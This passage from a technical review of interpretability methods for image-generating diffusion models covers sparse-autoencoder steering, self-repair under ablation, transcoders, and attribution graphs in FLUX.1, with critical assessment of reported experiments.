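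*SAeUron* describes a procedure that keeps the SAEs' reconstruction error, which accounts for 18 to 20% of the variance. The formula Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron and SAEmnesia omits this error term. If their experiments also omitted it, some of the artifacts would come from replacing activations with imperfect reconstructions rather than from the choice of features.

There is also evidence that SAE features can control generation, mostly for styles. SAeUron erased styles with one feature at each step and a multiplier of −1, and adding a style's features to a picture with an empty prompt produced that style. SAEParate erased 99.6% of styles with a multiplier of only −0.1, although its activations may be on a different scale. Nobody checked these style results for artifacts as Cassano and colleagues did for objects, so the edits may have damaged the images. The evidence against SAE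 features is therefore strong only for erasing objects by pushing a few features far below zero in a single block. It doesn't extend to adding content or to moderate changes in style.

### Learning the effect separately

PER uses a feature's activation and ignores its decoder direction. *CASL* (2026) replaces the decoder direction with one trained for the desired effect. It first trains an SAE on the U-Net bottleneck, freezes it, and then learns a linear map from the feature activations $s$ to a shift in the bottleneck:

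$$\Delta h = W_\Delta\,s + b_\Delta$$

Training uses 1,000 real images per concept and the same kind of CLIP loss as Asyrp. CASL then keeps only the feature with the largest weights in this map. If $w_i$ is that feature's column of $W_\Delta$, the edit at each position is

$$\Delta h = \alpha\,s_i\,w_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The feature's activation determines where the edit applies and how strongly, and $w_i$ determines what changes there. The SAE's own decoder direction plays no part.

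The researchers compared CASL with Asyrp, Concept Sliders and three other methods on photographs of celebrities. They introduced a measure called the editing precision ratio, which is the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute divided by the average change for all other attributes. A higher ratio means a more selective edit.

| Attribute | CASL | Asyrp | Concept Sliders |
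| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 0.95 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

CASL had the highest ratio for every attribute, but each figure comes from only 32 photographs. If the published spreads are standard deviations over photographs, CASL's lead over Asyrp is about twice its standard error for smiling and well within the margin of error for "young". The ratio also counts any change in the target score, even one in the wrong direction. Inverting and regenerating a photograph without an edit gives 0.68 for smiling and 0.77 for "young", so the Concept Sliders result for "young", 0.94, is only slightly higher than with no edit.

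When adding a smile, CASL and Asyrp matched the text equally well (CLIP score 0.192 for both), but CASL changed the picture less (LPIPS distance 0.24, against 0.36 for Asyrp). CASL's higher ratio is therefore less likely to come simply from a weaker edit.

The feature that CASL used to edit smiles was a poor detector of them. A classifier using only that feature told smiling faces from others with 67.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With the top 16 features from the same dictionary, accuracy rose to 99.3%. For editing, fewer features worked better, because adding more made the edits less selective. CASL's success is limited evidence that SAE features control attributes, since CASL trained the editing direction with an image-based loss.

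Directions trained only for detection can sometimes control the output too. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, used linear probes to read speed, direction of motion, momentum and gravity from the activations of three video-generating transformers. They report that adding a probe's direction to the activations could reverse the way a ball rolled. This doesn't establish that gravity, which the probes also read accurately, can be changed in the same way.

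## How features act through other features

Adding a decoder direction changes the activations that later layers take as input, and the effect on the image depends on how those layers process the change. They may amplify it, cancel it or be unaffected by it, depending on what else is active. In GANs, for example, activating the same door units produced a door on a wall but had no effect in the sky.

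Researchers have studied cancellation mostly in language models. When they ablate one component, others often make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers and traced part of it to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components added.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these neurons oppose the earlier component all along and don't switch on in response to the damage. They studied language models that judge whether a statement is true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the judgment, and they turned this signal down in stages. The strength $\lambda$ ran from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$ to the correct answer followed a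 nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A unit with positive $\gamma_r$ reinforces the signal, and a unit with negative $\gamma_r$ opposes it. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The sample contained only units whose output weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions may differ for other units.

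Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron with $\gamma_r=-3$ subtracts 3 in response. Setting the first neuron's signal to neutral removes both effects, so the score falls by only 7. This drop correctly measures the first neuron's total effect but understates its direct contribution. Ablation would also understate the direct contribution of an image feature that later features counteract. To find which features counteract or reinforce it, researchers have to trace connections between features, which is hard with SAEs.

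### Transcoders

The main obstacle to tracing how one feature affects another is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately. An SAE feature usually spreads over many MLP neurons, each with a nonlinear response, so its effect on a later feature changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one sentence can show that this feature helps activate a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname appears.

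They therefore replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which, unlike an SAE, receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training a transcoder $TC$ minimises $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-TC(x)\|^2$ plus a penalty on the activations $z$. If an earlier feature has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $f_i$, and a later feature has encoder row $e_j$, the earlier feature directly contributes $z_i\,(f_i\cdot e_j)$ to the later one. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

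In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov applied transcoders to FLUX.1 [schnell], a four-step version of FLUX.1. The model's first 19 blocks have separate text and image streams, which exchange information only through joint attention. The researchers trained one transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and, like the SAEs in TIDE, adjusts its input to the timestep.

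In a comparison at three blocks and three levels of sparsity, transcoders had errors about equal to or slightly lower than those of SAEs of the same design with similar numbers of active features. This is a good result because an SAE has the easier task of reconstructing its own input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a larger advantage in a small test model whose true features were known. There the transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE, and its output directions were closer to the true ones.

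A transcoder that approximates one MLP with low error isn't necessarily a good substitute for it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders changed a language model's predictions substantially more than sparse versions of the model's own neurons did. *DifFRACT* doesn't include that comparison. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures and small objects. The average cosine similarity between the final latents with and without the replacement was 0.78.

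### Tracing where an activation comes from

An attribution graph shows how earlier features contribute to a chosen target feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version for language models that *DifFRACT* adapts. For one prompt, one denoising step and one position, the procedure is:

1. Run the generator once and record its activations.
2. Freeze the attention weights at their recorded values, so that each attention layer only passes on fixed weighted sums.
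3. Freeze the number by which each normalisation layer divides its input.
4. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error, which leaves the output unchanged.
5. Compute the gradient of the target's pre-activation $h^*$, its value before ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, while holding the outputs of all MLPs constant.

Every direct path from an earlier feature to the target is now linear. As long as the same features stay active, $h^*$ is exactly a constant plus a sum of contributions. Feature $i$ contributes

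$$A_i = z_i\,(g\odot m)^\top f_i$$

where $z_i$ is its activation and $f_i$ its decoder direction. The gradient $g$ measures how strongly $h^*$ responds to each channel at the point where the feature's output joins the running sum. FLUX.1 multiplies the MLP's output by a gate $m$, channel by channel ($\odot$), before adding it. Replacing $z_if_i$ with a transcoder's error vector gives the error's contribution. Prompt tokens and patches of the noisy latent contribute their own vectors multiplied by the gradient at the first block, without a gate.

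For example, suppose a layer has two channels, the target feature is red, and $g\odot m$ is (2, −1) for every source. A stop-sign feature with activation 3 and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) contributes 3 × (1.6 − 0.6) = 3. A "white" feature with activation 2 and direction (0, 1) contributes 2 × (−1) = −2. A transcoder error of (0.5, 0.2) adds 0.8. If a prompt token adds 0.3, an image patch subtracts 0.1 and the constant is −0.5, the total is 1.5 and the red feature is active. Without the stop-sign feature, the total would be −1.5 and the red feature would be inactive. The decoder direction of the "white" feature determines what it adds to the layer, and the gradient determines whether that addition raises or lowers the total for red.

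The method holds the MLP outputs constant, so these contributions are direct. To find indirect contributions, it repeats the calculation for the most influential sources and then for their sources, up to 1,000 times. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on a single graphics card. After the method adds up each feature's contributions over all positions and removes the minor ones, a graph for an image-stream feature typically has about 310 nodes.

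The split is exact until the method drops small contributions, but not all of it is informative. For image-stream targets, features supply on average 46% of the input-dependent part of $h^*$, and error terms supply 30%. For text-stream targets, features supply 84%. To test the graphs, Mazur and colleagues removed single features from the original model and measured how much other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.69 for graphs with image-stream targets and 0.56 for those with text-stream targets. Ameisen and colleagues obtained 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

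Because attention is frozen, the graph traces the information that attention passes on but does not show why the model attends to a particular place. Ameisen and colleagues found that this can hide the most interesting step. When a language model answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph linked the answer to the letter B in the question but left out how the model had recognised the correct option.

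A transcoder can also match an MLP's output while computing it differently from the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that computes absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder gave it a dedicated feature, although the network treats that input like any other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that transcoders that write to several layers turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps. Each transcoder in *DifFRACT* writes to one layer, which should avoid the second problem but not the first.

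### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-stream features at each of the four denoising steps. At the first step, sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution, counting positive and negative contributions alike. By the last step their share was 5.4%, and the image stream accounted for the rest. Connections between the streams fell from 14.9% of all connections to 2.0%.

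Interventions followed the same pattern. Multiplying the activations of the text-stream cat features by −30 during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures. Doing so during the last two steps never removed it in 36 attempts. In the late steps, the prompt acts mostly through the partly formed picture it has already shaped. The word "cat" can therefore activate a cat feature in the image stream at the first step, and a visible cat can activate the same feature at the last step, although the feature's label stays the same.

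The shift was almost identical in FLUX.1 [dev], which takes 50 steps. The image stream's share rose from 22.1% to 93.9% over four comparable noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it rose from 8.5% to only 63.9%, partly because the prompt's embeddings continued to influence the later steps directly.

### Correcting a colour

FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt specifies a white one. In the graph for a red feature in the image stream, text features active on "stop sign" contribute positively and features for "white" contribute negatively, but the positive contributions are larger. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature alone, and then together with three of the text features that support it. They tested three prompts with 30 starting noises each. Suppressing the red feature alone corrected a minority of pictures, while suppressing all four features corrected 26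 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

Four features might work better than one no matter how the researchers chose them, so a second experiment compared several ways of choosing the red feature's three companions. It used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each. One method, co-activation, picks the text features most often active alongside the red feature across 48 prompts. An annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives percentages.

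| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Red feature and three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Red feature and three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

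The graph's choice of features clearly beat the red feature alone. Its lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant, so its main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the difference shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 when an AI model relabelled the pictures. One prompt, for a blue strawberry, also accounts for 30 of the roughly 33 objects that the graph's features destroyed, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the researchers included.

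The advantage was larger in the other two models, where an AI model did all the labelling. In FLUX.1 [dev], among pictures that were red without intervention, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% and destroyed 7.2% of objects, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they produced the requested colour in 65.7%, compared with 41.4% for co-activation, but still destroyed a third of the objects, compared with 57.6%.

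Mazur and colleagues suggest that suppressing the red feature alone often fails because the text features keep pushing it back up. This doesn't quite fit the intervention, which multiplies the feature's activation by −80, so a stronger push from the text features would make its contribution more negative. More likely, the text features also redden the object through other routes, which would explain why suppressing them helps. A multiplier of −80 is also far outside the range in which the graph's linear split applies, so the experiment tests which features matter, not how much each one contributes.

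Mazur and colleagues found these case studies through an exploratory search. They inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. The results show that a graph can lead to a useful edit, but not how often one does. Apart from the shift from text to image and the colour comparison, they did not repeat the case studies on other models.

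### Similar activity, different effects

Two image-stream features, one in layer 11 and one in layer 12, are active on reflections in water and mirrors. In the graph for the layer-12 feature, the layer-11 feature is by far the largest source. Their activating images suggest the same name for both, but suppressing them has different effects. Suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 pictures, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of them. For the layer-12 feature, the surface stayed intact in 18 of 48 such pictures. An AI model agreed with the human annotator on only 63% of the labels in this experiment, but its labels showed a difference in the same direction.

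A feature can also have an effect that no single intervention reveals. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and contributes negatively to cat features. Inverting it on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 pictures. Suppressing the main dog features usually removed the dog but produced a cat only once. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The combined test used weaker multipliers than the separate ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, the feature's effect on cats would be missed by looking only at the images that activate it, which suggest just "dog", or by inverting it alone, which appears to do nothing.

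The prompt, the partly formed image and other features determine when a feature is active, and later features determine how much of its contribution reaches the final image. A description based on the images that activate a feature can therefore differ from one based on the feature's effects, even when both are accurate, because much of the computation happens between what activates the feature and what appears in the final image.

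Text features can represent part of a prompt yet have almost no effect on the picture. For the prompt "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features active on "without" and on words such as "empty". Amplifying these features 30-fold left the cat out of 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without any intervention. Suppressing the text features for the cat itself removed it from all 80 pictures. The graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so they can't show whether a later block would have used the information about the cat's absence.
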